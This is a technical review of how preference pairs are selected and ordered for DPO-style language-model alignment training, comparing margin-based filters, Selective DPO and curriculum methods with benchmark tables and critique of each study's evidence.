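This theorem supports a method that picks a new pair after every update, whereas the filter Huang and colleagues tested scores the dataset once. The method also assumes that the rewards are right, so it favours pairs where the model's preference strongly contradicts them, which alignment potential was designed to avoid.

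They then tried the score on data that the model generates itself. In a self-play method called eva, a language model rewrites existing prompts into new ones and answers them, and a reward model labels the answers. The original eva selects prompts by explicit margin. Huang and colleagues began with 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and added 10,000 more pairs, either from further UltraFeedback prompts or from the generated data. The LC win rates, in per cent, were:

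| Model and loss | More UltraFeedback | Generated, largest explicit margin | Generated, alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 42.67 | 39.97 | 42.82 |
| Llama, SimPO | 35.75 | 41.12 | 43.76 |
| Gemma, DPO | 62.56 | 63.32 | 63.88 |
| Gemma, SimPO | 66.43 | 66.78 | 66.85 |

Alignment potential scored highest in every row, but it led the runner-up by more than one point only for Llama with SimPO. The Arena-Hard results are similar, with a lead of 2.0 points in that setting and differences of 0.4 points or less in the others.

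These runs generated the new data first and then filtered it. In eva's original order, which filters the old prompts before rewriting them, alignment potential still beat the explicit margin on LC win rate in all four settings, but it lost to plain extra UltraFeedback data in three of them.

In a larger test, Gemma trained on 30,000 selected pairs scored 2.3 points higher on LC win rate and 3.4 points higher on Arena-Hard than Gemma trained on a full-size UltraFeedback dataset of about 60,000 pairs. The selected pairs came from a pool that included newly generated prompts, so the gain reflects both the new data and better selection.

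### Difficulty with an oracle reward model

Wibisono and colleagues define difficulty by the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so an easy pair has a large explicit margin. With ordinary reward models, this measure confounds difficulty with label errors. Suppose the reward model's estimate of the gap has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate has the wrong sign about 0.1% of the time if the true gap is 3, and about 31% of the time if it is 0.5. A subset of hard pairs therefore also has many wrong labels, and a poor result from training on it could be due to either the difficulty or the labels.

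The experimenters assume an oracle, a reward model whose scores they treat as the truth. They then know the exact reward margin of each pair and can compare easy and hard pairs without worrying that the reward model misjudged them. They can also add errors to the margins afterwards to see whether the result still holds.

One study compared easy and hard pairs in reward model training, DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Easier pairs consistently gave better results than harder ones, particularly with smaller base models, and the advantage persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on only the easiest 20% often matched or exceeded training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the post-training compute.

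If pairs with large gaps work better even when an oracle supplies the true rewards, errors in the reward estimates can't fully explain their advantage elsewhere. A small true gap seems to make a pair less useful in itself. This is plausible because two almost equally good responses teach the model little about quality.

An oracle makes the reward exact, but it doesn't control for other differences between the responses. Responses with very different rewards may also differ more in length, style or topic. Huang and Goyal (2025) argue in *DCRM* that such irrelevant differences add noise to what the model learns, and that the best pairs combine a large reward margin with a small distance between the responses. The oracle comparison also concerns explicit margins, so it doesn't contradict the finding that small implicit margins can help.

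### One word for several measures

Other studies that rank pairs by an outside score mostly agree with Wibisono and colleagues. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating difference, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained on each subset separately with the same DPO loss. Subsets with larger differences gave higher length-controlled and raw win rates, and their training loss fell faster. Because the subsets were equal in size, the amount of data can't explain the result.

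*Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) split a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness into easy pairs, where a reward model clearly separated the two responses, and hard pairs, where it did not. DPO reached an average reward of 1.907 when trained on the 20,000 easy pairs, compared with 1.859 on all 80,000. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates its own responses during training, did better with the full set of prompts than with only the easy or only the hard ones. A filter that suits DPO may therefore be wrong for another training method, even when difficulty is measured the same way.

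Lin and colleagues offer a statistical reason for preferring pairs with large reward differences. A reward model trains on a finite sample, so the loss it minimises differs from the loss it would have on unlimited data. They calculated the mean squared error between these two losses and found that it was lower for pairs with larger and more consistent reward differences. They extended the derivation to DPO.

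Set side by side, the results split mostly by the kind of score.

| Study | Score | Pairs that trained better models |
|---|---|---|
| Wibisono and colleagues | Reward gap under an oracle | Large |
| *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* | Rating difference | Large |
| *Mixed Preference Optimization* | Explicit margin | Large, for DPO |
| Huang and colleagues | Explicit margin | Large |
| Huang and colleagues | Implicit margin, absolute value | Small |
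| Yang and colleagues | Implicit margin, absolute value | Small |
| Qi and colleagues | Implicit margin, with sign | Small |
| Gao and colleagues | Validation loss | Low loss, which means a large signed margin |

Every explicit score in the table favours large margins, and the results favouring small margins all come from implicit scores. Much of the apparent conflict therefore disappears when we name the measure instead of calling pairs "hard". A pair can be easy for a reward model to judge even though the language model hasn't learned it, and alignment potential is designed to select such pairs.

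Some studies add to the confusion by using "difficulty" to describe the prompt rather than the pair of responses. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, found that training on only the easiest 30% of prompts improved results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. An earlier version, *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025), measures a prompt's difficulty by the average reward of the model's sampled responses. A prompt with a low average can still produce two responses with very different rewards, so a dataset without hard prompts may contain many small-margin pairs. Li, Wang and Zhao (2026) make a related distinction for DPO between the complexity of the input and the ambiguity of the output.

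For GRPO, difficulty often means how rarely the model solves a problem, and the main findings also conflict. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) found the largest gains on the hardest prompts. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), medium-difficulty mathematics problems worked best in all three model settings, beating the full dataset by 0.5 to 1.0 points on average. Training on hard problems alone lowered the average by 1.1 to 11.2 points.

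The way GRPO learns can account for both results. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the prompt. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight independent answers contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is 99% at p = 0.5, 57% at p = 0.1 and 8% at p = 0.01. Hard problems that the model sometimes solves stay useful longer than easy ones, because the model soon gets the easy ones right every time. Problems it never solves are useless from the start. None of this depends on the reward gap in a preference pair, so neither paper contradicts the GRPO result of Wibisono and colleagues.

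### Label noise and what remains in dispute

Label noise makes pairs with small explicit margins look worse than they would on clean data. It also makes pairs with strongly negative implicit margins risky to keep. Deng and colleagues explain that BeeS reduces this risk by giving low priority to any pair with a low margin from even one source.

Gao and colleagues trained on two datasets, one with known labelling errors and one with a reputation for high quality. Adding hard pairs, meaning those with high validation loss, lowered performance on both datasets for all four models they tried, but the drop was larger on the dataset with the errors. Labelling errors therefore seem to explain part of the harm from hard pairs. Gao and colleagues attribute the rest to the models' limited capacity. The datasets also differ in size and content, so we can't tell from this comparison precisely how much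 of the harm comes from each cause.

Noise and terminology explain all but one of the disagreements, which concerns signed implicit margins. Qi and colleagues keep the pairs with the lowest signed margins, which are also the pairs with the highest validation loss when a single model scores them. Gao and colleagues remove such pairs, yet both groups report gains from DPO on versions of UltraFeedback.

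Qi and colleagues scored pairs with a ready-made model that had already had several rounds of preference training, whereas Gao and colleagues trained their scoring models on halves of the dataset being scored. This difference could matter because a pair that contradicts Qi's model may simply reflect preferences that differ from those in the model's earlier training data, while a pair that contradicts Gao's models doesn't fit the rest of its own dataset. A poor fit with its own dataset seems a better sign that a pair is mislabeled or unusually hard.

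The evidence for small signed margins in DPO is also weak. The gains over a random tenth of the data were only about one point, and the five baselines didn't include the tenth with the largest implicit margins. A direct test would be to score one dataset with both kinds of model, then train the same base model on the lowest, middle and highest tenths by each model's margins. Results from the middle tenths would show whether small margins help because the model is uncertain or because it is wrong.

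The answer may also depend on the model being trained. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data* (2026) estimates how training on each pair changes a model's performance on validation data, and finds that a pair that helps one model can harm another. It combines two scores that take less compute, so that their errors partly cancel, and reports better alignment with less data across several model families. If usefulness varies this much between models, a filter needs testing on the model it selects data for. Qi and colleagues found that three different scoring models selected about equally good data, but they trained the same small reward model each time, so they didn't test whether the best data depends on the model being trained.

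## Dropping pairs the model finds too hard: Selective DPO

Selective DPO, which Gao and colleagues presented at ICML 2025, is on the other side of the dispute over signed margins. It removes the pairs with the highest validation loss. They argue that a model's size limits what it can learn from preference data, and that pairs beyond its capacity make it worse even when their labels are correct. To test this, they trained on the same data in random order and in order of difficulty, so their study also bears on scheduling.

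### How long a pair takes to learn

The argument needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't change from one training run to the next. Let m_t be the implicit margin of a held-out pair after t updates. In symbols, the pair's learned step is

$$\mathrm{LS} = \min\{\,t_0 : m_t > \delta \ \text{ for all } t > t_0\,\}, \qquad \delta = 0.4$$

With a threshold of 0.4, a pair whose margins over five updates are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 has a learned step of 3, because the margin is below the threshold at the third update and stays above it afterwards. This threshold is fairly low, since at a margin of 0.4 the model gives the chosen response a 60% chance of beating the rejected one.

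Gao and colleagues tracked 300 UltraFeedback test pairs, whose learned steps ran from 1 to 948. Models with two to nine billion parameters learned the pairs in a consistent order.

Validation loss needs only one measurement at the end of a run, rather than a record of the whole run. The two measures rank pairs in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93, and place mostly the same pairs in the harder half.

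Some of this agreement follows from the definitions. A margin of 0.4 corresponds to a loss of 0.51, so any pair that a run has learned by its last step must have a loss below 0.51 under the final model. The correlations show that validation loss is a good substitute for the learned step, but they don't show why a pair is hard, since models would also learn a mislabelled pair late in every run.

Response length, reward model margins and GPT-4 ratings are poor substitutes for validation loss. Gao and colleagues divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult groups by validation loss and found that the groups overlapped heavily on all three measures, although difficult pairs tended to have longer responses and more negative reward margins. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* uses rating differences anyway, because the ratings come with the dataset and measures such as DPO loss take more computation.

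### The algorithm

Selective DPO first ranks every pair by its average validation loss, using the six scoring models trained on half-datasets. It keeps the τ per cent with the lowest loss, then trains a fresh copy of the SFT model on them with DPO, in one pass from easy to hard.

Gao and colleagues set τ to 50 for UltraFeedback. Keeping many more pairs or very few lowered the score. Using more scoring models raised the LC win rate, and they chose six to balance performance against compute.

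The method trains the final model on less data but takes more computation overall. Six passes over half the dataset equal three full passes, and the final run adds half a pass, for a total of 3.5 compared with one for ordinary DPO. Scoring the pairs takes further computation. The small-margin filter of Qi and colleagues needs much less computation if a suitable selector already exists.

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) also build this kind of filter into the DPO loss in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, removing the hardest, most ambiguous pairs. They worry that these pairs can dominate the gradient when the reference model is poorly aligned with human preferences. This fits how DPO weights pairs, since pairs the model can't learn keep a large weight throughout the run.

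### All pairs shuffled, all pairs sorted, easy pairs shuffled

The central experiment compared three ways of training:

- all pairs in random order, which is ordinary DPO;
- all pairs sorted from lowest to highest validation loss;
- only the easiest pairs, in random order.

Gao and colleagues ran all three on SFT versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used UltraFeedback and the much smaller, reputedly high-quality Argilla-dpo-mix-7k. The easy subset was half of UltraFeedback and 60% of the Argilla data. Each run made one pass and used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. They repeated the runs with three random seeds.

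They scored checkpoints throughout each run on the AlpacaEval prompts, with the reward model ArmoRM as the judge.

Performance fell when the sorted runs reached the difficult pairs. Gao and colleagues report that training on those pairs lowered win rate on UltraFeedback by an average of 9.4%. For all four models and both datasets, training on only the easy pairs worked better than training on all of them. Results were also similar whether the easy pairs were sorted or shuffled. Gao and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from leaving out the difficult pairs, not from the order.

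Testing whether selection and scheduling combine requires four runs, including one that trains on only the easy pairs in sorted order. This design has no separate run for that, but the sorted run includes it, because at the cut-off it has trained on exactly those pairs in that order.

| | Shuffled | Sorted easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Ordinary DPO | End of the sorted run |
| Easy pairs | Easy pairs shuffled | Sorted run stopped at the cut-off |

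The bottom row shows that order had about zero effect once the difficult pairs were removed. This held for several models and both datasets, so it is good evidence against a large benefit from sorting a filtered dataset, though it doesn't rule out a benefit of a point or so.

The left column shows the effect of selection without sorting. In the same column, the score halfway through the ordinary DPO run is a rough control for the amount of data, because the model has by then trained on a random half of the pairs. On UltraFeedback, that score is the right comparison for the easy half.

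The top row gives the effect of order on the full dataset, but Gao and colleagues plotted these scores as curves and did not tabulate the final values, so the combined effect can't be calculated exactly. If sorting gains nothing on the easy pairs, the combined effect is the gain from sorting the full dataset with its sign reversed. For example, if the sorted run ended two points above ordinary DPO, the combined effect would be −2, meaning that the filter had already captured all the gain from sorting. If the sorted run ended two points below, the combined effect would be +2, but only because filtering had removed the pairs that made sorting harmful. Sorting would not improve on the filter alone in either case.

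The learning rate complicates the comparison in the bottom row. The paper lists the learning rates but not how they changed during a run. If the rate decayed as usual, updates were very small by the end of the run on shuffled easy pairs but still large when the sorted run was cut off. Small final updates usually improve a model's score, so the sorted order could have a modest advantage even if the scores are equal.

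Learning-rate decay would strengthen the evidence against the difficult pairs, because the score fell even though those pairs come last in the sorted run, when the updates would be smallest.

The tuning mostly favoured ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues tried five learning rates for the shuffled runs on all pairs and used the best one for the other two conditions. For Llama on UltraFeedback, however, the best rate was the highest they tried, so that baseline might have improved with a higher one.

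*On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization* reports a milder version of the same harm. Adding difficult prompts to training slightly lowered overall performance. The study measures the difficulty of prompts rather than pairs, so it supports leaving out hard data in general more than it supports using validation loss to find that data.

### Label errors, forgetting and the learning rate

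Difficult pairs could harm training for reasons other than the model's limited capacity. Gao and colleagues tested three other possible reasons, all with Mistral-7B on the Argilla data.

The Selective DPO paper concludes that wrong labels, the most obvious explanation for the decline, are not its main cause. It sorted the pairs by validation loss, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the hardest 40%, and trained again, but the decline remained.

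This is a weak test, because swapping every label helps only if most of them are wrong. If 30% of the labels in the hardest group were wrong, swapping them all would leave 70% wrong. The result makes it unlikely that nearly all the difficult pairs are mislabelled, but a minority could still be mislabelled and harm training. The dataset also matters, since UltraFeedback is the one with known labelling errors.

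Gao and colleagues got better evidence from a more selective correction on UltraFeedback. They used ArmoRM to identify mislabelled pairs, swapped only those, and trained with ordinary DPO. The LC win rate rose from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama. They also tried label smoothing, which changes the loss to assume that each label has only a 60% chance of being right, and got 15.2% for Mistral and 17.7% for Llama. Correcting labels therefore produced little of the gain from Selective DPO, though ArmoRM would have missed some errors and introduced others.

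Another possibility is that the difficult pairs are a different kind of text, and a model that moves on to them forgets what it learned from the easy ones. To test this, Gao and colleagues filled a fraction ε of each batch with random pairs and the rest with pairs in sorted order, so that the model kept seeing easy pairs until the end of training. With ε = 0.25, for example, a batch of 64 would have 16 random pairs and 48 sorted ones. Mixing in random pairs did no better than plain sorting.

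They also raised and lowered the learning rate. Neither change removed or delayed the decline, which is evidence that a badly chosen rate was not the cause. Because this test changed the overall rate and not how it decays, it doesn't show how a different schedule would affect the sorted runs.

Examples from the Argilla data suggest that pairs are hard for more than one reason. Gao and colleagues printed three pairs from each of three points in the ranking. In the easiest three, the chosen response is sensible and the rejected one is written in the voice of an excitable character who giggles and bounces. Around the 60% mark, where Mistral's performance starts to decline, the labels are right but the tasks require more skill. One is to add two long numbers, and another is to translate Japanese into Filipino.

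Some of the pairs ranked hardest are plainly mislabeled. One prompt asks the model to punctuate a short phrase. The rejected response does so, while the chosen one adds an unrequested description of the coast of Alaska. In another pair, the chosen response has the gushing style that is rejected in the easiest examples. The scoring models had probably learned from many other pairs that this style loses, so they gave this pair a high loss. Because such a pair conflicts with the rest of the dataset, its high loss is weak evidence about the model's capacity.

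Nine examples are too few to show how common each kind of pair is. But they suggest that model capacity matters most in the middle of the difficulty ranking, and that label errors and unusual preferences matter more at the hardest end. A filter that drops the hardest 40 or 50% of pairs removes both kinds of pair.

### Larger models can use harder pairs

If difficult pairs hurt training because they exceed a model's capacity, a larger model should benefit from more of them. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes, ten times each, on the Argilla data sorted from easy to hard. They fitted a parabola to the win rates measured during training and took its peak as the best share of the data to train on.

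| Parameters | Best share of the data |
|---|---|
| 3 billion | 63.7% |
| 7 billion | 71.2% |
| 14 billion | 81.3% |

The dataset has about 7,000 pairs, so roughly 1,200 pairs were too hard for the smallest model but still useful to the largest. This is the strongest evidence for the capacity explanation. If those pairs were mislabelled, more training on them shouldn't have improved any of the models. Wibisono and colleagues found that easy pairs help smaller base models most, which also supports this explanation.

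The exact percentages are less certain. The three models belong to one family, and fitting a parabola assumes that the noisy scores have a single smooth peak. The peak also comes from stopping a sorted run early, so it reflects how far training had progressed as well as which pairs the model had seen. A larger model might peak later because it learns more slowly at the chosen learning rate. The learning rate test is some evidence against this, since changing the rate did not delay Mistral's decline, but Gao and colleagues didn't report that test for the three Qwen models. Shuffled runs on different shares of the data would settle whether the peak depends on the pairs or on training progress.

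Small and large models also largely agreed on which pairs were easy and which were hard. They differed mainly in how difficult a pair they could handle.

This suggests that developers could save computation by training smaller scoring models. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a 7B model on pairs that 3B models had ranked. It helped moderately, but slightly less than a ranking from 7B scoring models. A small model can therefore do most of the scoring, provided that the developer chooses the cut-off for the larger model, because a cut-off at 64% would discard pairs that the 7B model could have learned from.

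### Results on UltraFeedback

For the main benchmark comparison, Gao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, sorted from easy to hard. The official AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge instead of ArmoRM. The comparison includes SimPO and WPO, a variant of DPO that reweights preference pairs. All scores are win rates in per cent.

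| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2, LC | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 20.8 | 16.6 |
| WPO | 24.4 | 23.7 | 16.7 |
| Selective DPO with LoRA | 25.4 | 27.4 | 16.2 |
| Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 |

| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, LC | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
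| DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 20.3 | 23.4 |
| WPO | 23.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Selective DPO with LoRA | 21.1 | 18.3 | 22.7 |
| Selective DPO | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 |

Selective DPO raised the LC win rate over DPO by 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama. The difference between two AlpacaEval scores at these levels has a standard error of about two points, so sampling error in the prompts can't explain either gain. Selective DPO's lead over WPO was only 2.7 points for Mistral and 1.8 for Llama, which could be due to chance. On Arena-Hard, it beat the best competing method by less than one point for each model.

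The abstract in the ICML proceedings reports a 9 to 16% improvement in win rate, as did the earlier preprint. A summary for general readers gives these figures in percentage points. The range matches the gains in raw win rate, which were 16.4 points for Mistral and 9.8 for Llama. The length-controlled gains are smaller.

These scores can't show how much the filter and the order each contributed, because Selective DPO trains on easy pairs sorted by difficulty while the baseline trains on all pairs in random order. Gao and colleagues say they sort the selected pairs to make full use of the difficulty ranking, although their earlier comparison had found little benefit from sorting. They did not report official benchmark scores for Selective DPO with the selected pairs shuffled. The evidence that selection accounts for most of the gain comes from the earlier runs, which used LoRA and a reward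 model as judge.

The DPO scores in the two tables come from the SimPO paper, so other differences in training could explain part of the gain. Later studies of two other methods, MixDPO and SamS, reran Selective DPO for their own comparisons.

The choice of cut-off may also slightly inflate the AlpacaEval results. Gao and colleagues decided to keep half of UltraFeedback after seeing the curves from the three-way comparison, which measured win rates on the same 805 prompts. They did not use Arena-Hard to make this choice, so it is a cleaner test. The gains over DPO on Arena-Hard were still 6.6 points for Mistral and 8.2 for Llama.

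For Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, Selective DPO had a higher raw win rate than SimPO and WPO, but its LC win rate was only comparable.

### Longer answers and weaker mathematics

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer responses, and this shows in the scores. With ordinary DPO, the raw win rate was lower than the length-controlled win rate, by 2.6 points for Mistral and 2.7 for Llama. With Selective DPO, the raw win rate was higher than the length-controlled one, by 1.8 points for Mistral and 0.4 for Llama. The judge's bias towards long answers therefore accounts for part of the raw gain.

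They attribute the tendency to a possible bias in the data, but the cause is unclear. The difficult pairs the filter removes tend to have longer responses, so it isn't just keeping the pairs with the longest ones. The difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses also varied little with difficulty.

Removing difficult pairs can also weaken some of the model's other skills. Gao and colleagues tested this on six standard benchmarks. The largest change was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The scores are accuracies in per cent.

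| Model | SFT | DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.7 | 30.4 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.4 | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.6 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.9 | 44.4 | 43.7 |

Mistral's accuracy fell to less than half of what it was with ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues give two reasons. The filter removes many mathematical pairs because they are often difficult, and Mistral often found the right answer but gave it in a conversational style, without the format the benchmark requires. All four models scored lower than with ordinary DPO, Llama by six points, although Gao and colleagues describe the problem as particular to Mistral.

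Selective DPO's average score on the six benchmarks was 0.8 to 2.1 points lower than DPO's for three of the four models and 0.6 points higher for Qwen. These differences are small compared with the gains on AlpacaEval 2.

Keeping 60% of UltraFeedback instead of 50% brought Mistral's GSM8K accuracy back to 28.6%, close to the DPO level. Its average over the six benchmarks rose from 58.4% to 62.1%, above DPO's 60.5%. Gao and colleagues also suggest adding more mathematical pairs, or an SFT loss that keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour. Because such a small change in the cut-off had a large effect, a developer who tunes it on chat prompts alone could remove pairs the model needs for other tasks.

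## Training from easy pairs to hard ones: curriculum DPO

Selective DPO sorts its pairs, but Gao and colleagues found that the order made little difference once they had removed the hardest pairs. Other methods keep all or nearly all of the pairs and rely on the order. They often score well above ordinary DPO, but most also change something else, such as the number of pairs per prompt, the reference model or how often each pair appears. Some of the gain may come from those changes.

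### Curri-DPO: three pairs per prompt

Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues introduced Curri-DPO (also spelled Curry-DPO) in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences* (2024). They believe it was the first use of a curriculum in DPO. The method makes three preference pairs from each prompt instead of the usual one. They used two datasets with four responses per prompt, UltraFeedback (rated by GPT-4) and OpenAssistant (rated by people).

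Let R₁ to R₄ be the four responses, ranked from best to worst. Curri-DPO always uses R₁ as the chosen response and trains on it against R₄ first, then R₃, then R₂. The rating difference shrinks at each stage, so the two responses become harder to tell apart. Another version orders the three pairs without outside ratings, using the difference in log-probability under the reference model.

Curri-DPO sorts the pairs within each prompt, but not across the dataset. Suppose the four responses to one prompt have ratings of 9, 8.5, 8 and 7.5, and those to another have ratings of 9, 5, 4 and 2. The first stage then includes a pair whose ratings differ by only 1.5, and the last stage includes one whose ratings differ by 4. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) keeps the stages of Curri-DPO but puts all pairs in a single order, using a measure of difficulty that depends on the model. Curri-DPO's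 arrangement has one advantage for testing the effect of order, because every prompt appears in every stage, while in a single order the mix of topics can change along with the difficulty.

Zephyr-7B trained with Curri-DPO scored 7.43 on MT-Bench. On three other sets of test prompts, its win rates were between 87% and 91%, and Pattnaik and colleagues report gains of up to 7.5% over DPO with one pair per prompt.

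That comparison changes three things at once: the model trains on three times as many pairs, it sees them in order, and the reference model changes between stages. Isolating the effect of order requires another run on the same pairs in shuffled order. Pattnaik and colleagues made a comparison of this kind and report that introducing the pairs in order works better than pooling them. Extra pairs also seem to have limited value, since using all six possible pairs per prompt brought very little further gain.

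### Renewing the reference model

Curri-DPO uses the SFT model as the reference for the first stage, then uses the model from each stage as the reference for the next. According to *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, this is meant to let each stage concentrate on its own pairs instead of relearning what earlier stages taught.

Renewing the reference also changes how strongly DPO trains on each pair. When the current model becomes the reference, every margin returns to zero, so a pair that ended the stage with a margin of 2 would get about four times its previous weight. This matters in Curri-DPO because all three pairs share the chosen response, R₁. With a fixed reference, later pairs would tend to start with positive margins, and therefore lower weights, because the first stage has made R₁ more probable.

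Each renewal also allows the model to drift further from the SFT model. DPO's closed-form solution shows by how much in an idealised case. If each stage reached its optimum for the same reward r, the three stages would multiply together:

$$\pi_3(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{3\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

A single run with β reduced to a third would have the same solution as three stages with renewed references. Real runs stop well before the optimum and use different pairs at each stage, so the factor of three is only a guide. But a staged run with renewed references can beat a pooled run with one fixed reference just because the drift penalty is weaker. Pattnaik and colleagues list renewing the reference as one of three effective parts of their method, along with the extra pairs and the order. A cleaner test of order would renew the reference on the same schedule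 in the shuffled run.

### Measuring two kinds of difficulty

Li, Geng and colleagues included such a control in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). Their main idea is that a pair can be hard because the prompt is complex or because the two responses are similar in quality, and that a curriculum should account for both.

They measure prompt complexity by how much a model's answers vary. The SFT model writes ten responses to the prompt, and a separate model, Llama-2-7B, computes the perplexity of each, which is high when the text is improbable under that model. The prompt's complexity is the standard deviation of the ten perplexities:

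$$\mathrm{PC}(x) = \mathrm{StdDev}_{i=1,\dots,10}\left(\mathrm{PPL}(y^{(i)}\mid x)\right)$$

The score could be high for a prompt that is merely open-ended. A request for a poem allows many answers, while a hard arithmetic problem may have only one. In a sample of UltraFeedback prompts, however, the score had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings of complexity and 0.71 with the number of reasoning steps required, but only 0.31 with prompt length. Scoring all 64,000 prompts took about 18 hours on one A100 GPU.

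The other measure, pairwise distinguishability, is the absolute difference between the scores that a judge gives the two responses:

$$\mathrm{PD}(y_w, y_l\mid x) = \left|S(y_w\mid x) - S(y_l\mid x)\right|$$

This is the absolute value of a rating difference or an explicit margin. A pair with a large value counts as easy, even if the judge prefers the response labelled as worse. The two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12 on UltraFeedback and 0.08 on OpenAssistant.

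Li and colleagues divide each measure into three levels, which gives a grid of nine cells. In the table below, the first digit of each cell's label is the level of prompt complexity, and the second is how hard the responses are to tell apart. Cell 13, for example, contains simple prompts with very similar responses.

| Path | Order of the cells |
|---|---|
| Prompt complexity first | 11, 12, 13, 21, 22, 23, 31, 32, 33 |
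| Distinguishability first | 11, 21, 31, 12, 22, 32, 13, 23, 33 |
| By sum, simpler prompts first in a tie | 11, 12, 21, 13, 22, 31, 23, 32, 33 |
| By sum, clearer pairs first in a tie | 11, 21, 12, 31, 22, 13, 32, 23, 33 |

The two sum-based paths move diagonally, so both kinds of difficulty rise together. Training in each new cell also includes pairs from the previous cell, equal to 20% of the new cell's size, which makes the change between stages more gradual. The reference model changes whenever the current model drifts far enough that the estimated Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two exceeds 0.05.

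An adaptive version chooses the path during training. After each stage, it measures the DPO loss on held-out pairs from every unvisited cell and moves to the cell where the loss has fallen most since the previous stage. The model has not trained on that cell, so the fall comes from what it learned elsewhere. The rule therefore favours cells that resemble the recent training data, which may not be the cells where direct training would help most. On UltraFeedback, its path was close to the last one in the table. Their rank correlation was 0.82, which means they disagree on the order of roughly three of the 36 possible pairs among the nine cells.

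### The gradient-variance argument

Li and colleagues justify the two measures by the variance of DPO's gradient, meaning how much the update differs from pair to pair. A pair's gradient is proportional to wg, where w is its DPO weight and g is the difference between the two responses' log-probability gradients. If w and g are roughly independent, the variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[wg] \approx \mathbb{E}[w]^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Var}[g] + \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g\rVert^2\right]\mathrm{Var}[w]$$

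They argue that complex prompts increase the first part because the model assigns inconsistent probabilities to the responses. Similar responses increase the second part because their margins fluctuate around zero, which makes the weights vary widely. A curriculum that sorts by only one measure would therefore leave the other source of noise uncontrolled.

The claim about similar responses doesn't follow, because weights vary least when all the margins are close to zero. For example, margins between −0.4 and 0.4 give weights between 0.40 and 0.60.

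The measurements give the argument more support, though their labels are confusing. Li and colleagues trained a model with ordinary DPO and found that gradient variance was 5.4 times higher in the most difficult cell than in the easiest. It rose by a factor of about 2.7 to 3.2 with prompt complexity and 1.7 to 2.0 along the other axis, PD. But the cells with the highest variance are labeled "high PD", which by the paper's definition means that the responses are easy to tell apart. Another chart in the paper shows win rates falling as PD rises, so in both places the label probably refers to the difficulty level rather than the raw score, which would make the measurements fit the argument.

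A curriculum that keeps every pair still includes the noisy ones and moves them to the end of training. This could help if early updates matter most, but showing that it does requires comparing training runs.

### The effect of order, with a control for stages

For the main comparison, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs with five random seeds. One baseline, the random curriculum, has the same nine stages, overlap between stages and rule for updating the reference model, but assigns pairs to stages at random. The scores are averages, with win rates in per cent.

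| Method | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, LC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 8.15 | 35.2 | 28.6 |
| Pooled DPO (all pairs, shuffled) | 7.98 | 33.1 | 26.4 |
| DPO weighted by reward difference | 8.20 | 36.5 | 29.9 |
| Random curriculum | 8.08 | 34.5 | 27.8 |
| Sorted by prompt complexity only | 8.12 | 35.9 | 29.3 |
| Sorted by distinguishability only | 8.28 | 38.5 | 32.1 |
| Grid, prompt complexity first | 8.35 | 39.2 | 33.0 |
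| Grid, distinguishability first | 8.32 | 38.8 | 32.6 |
| Grid, by sum, simpler prompts first | 8.42 | 40.5 | 34.2 |
| Grid, by sum, clearer pairs first | 8.48 | 41.2 | 35.1 |
| Grid, adaptive path | 8.52 | 41.8 | 35.6 |

The random curriculum scored slightly below ordinary DPO, so stages and renewed references did not help by themselves. Sorting by distinguishability alone raised the LC win rate 4.3 points above the random curriculum's, and the best fixed path through the grid added another 3.0. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.6 to 0.9 points, so random variation in training can't explain the total gain of 7.3 points. This is stronger evidence for an effect of order than the original Curri-DPO results, because the random and sorted curricula used the same stages, overlap and renewal rule.

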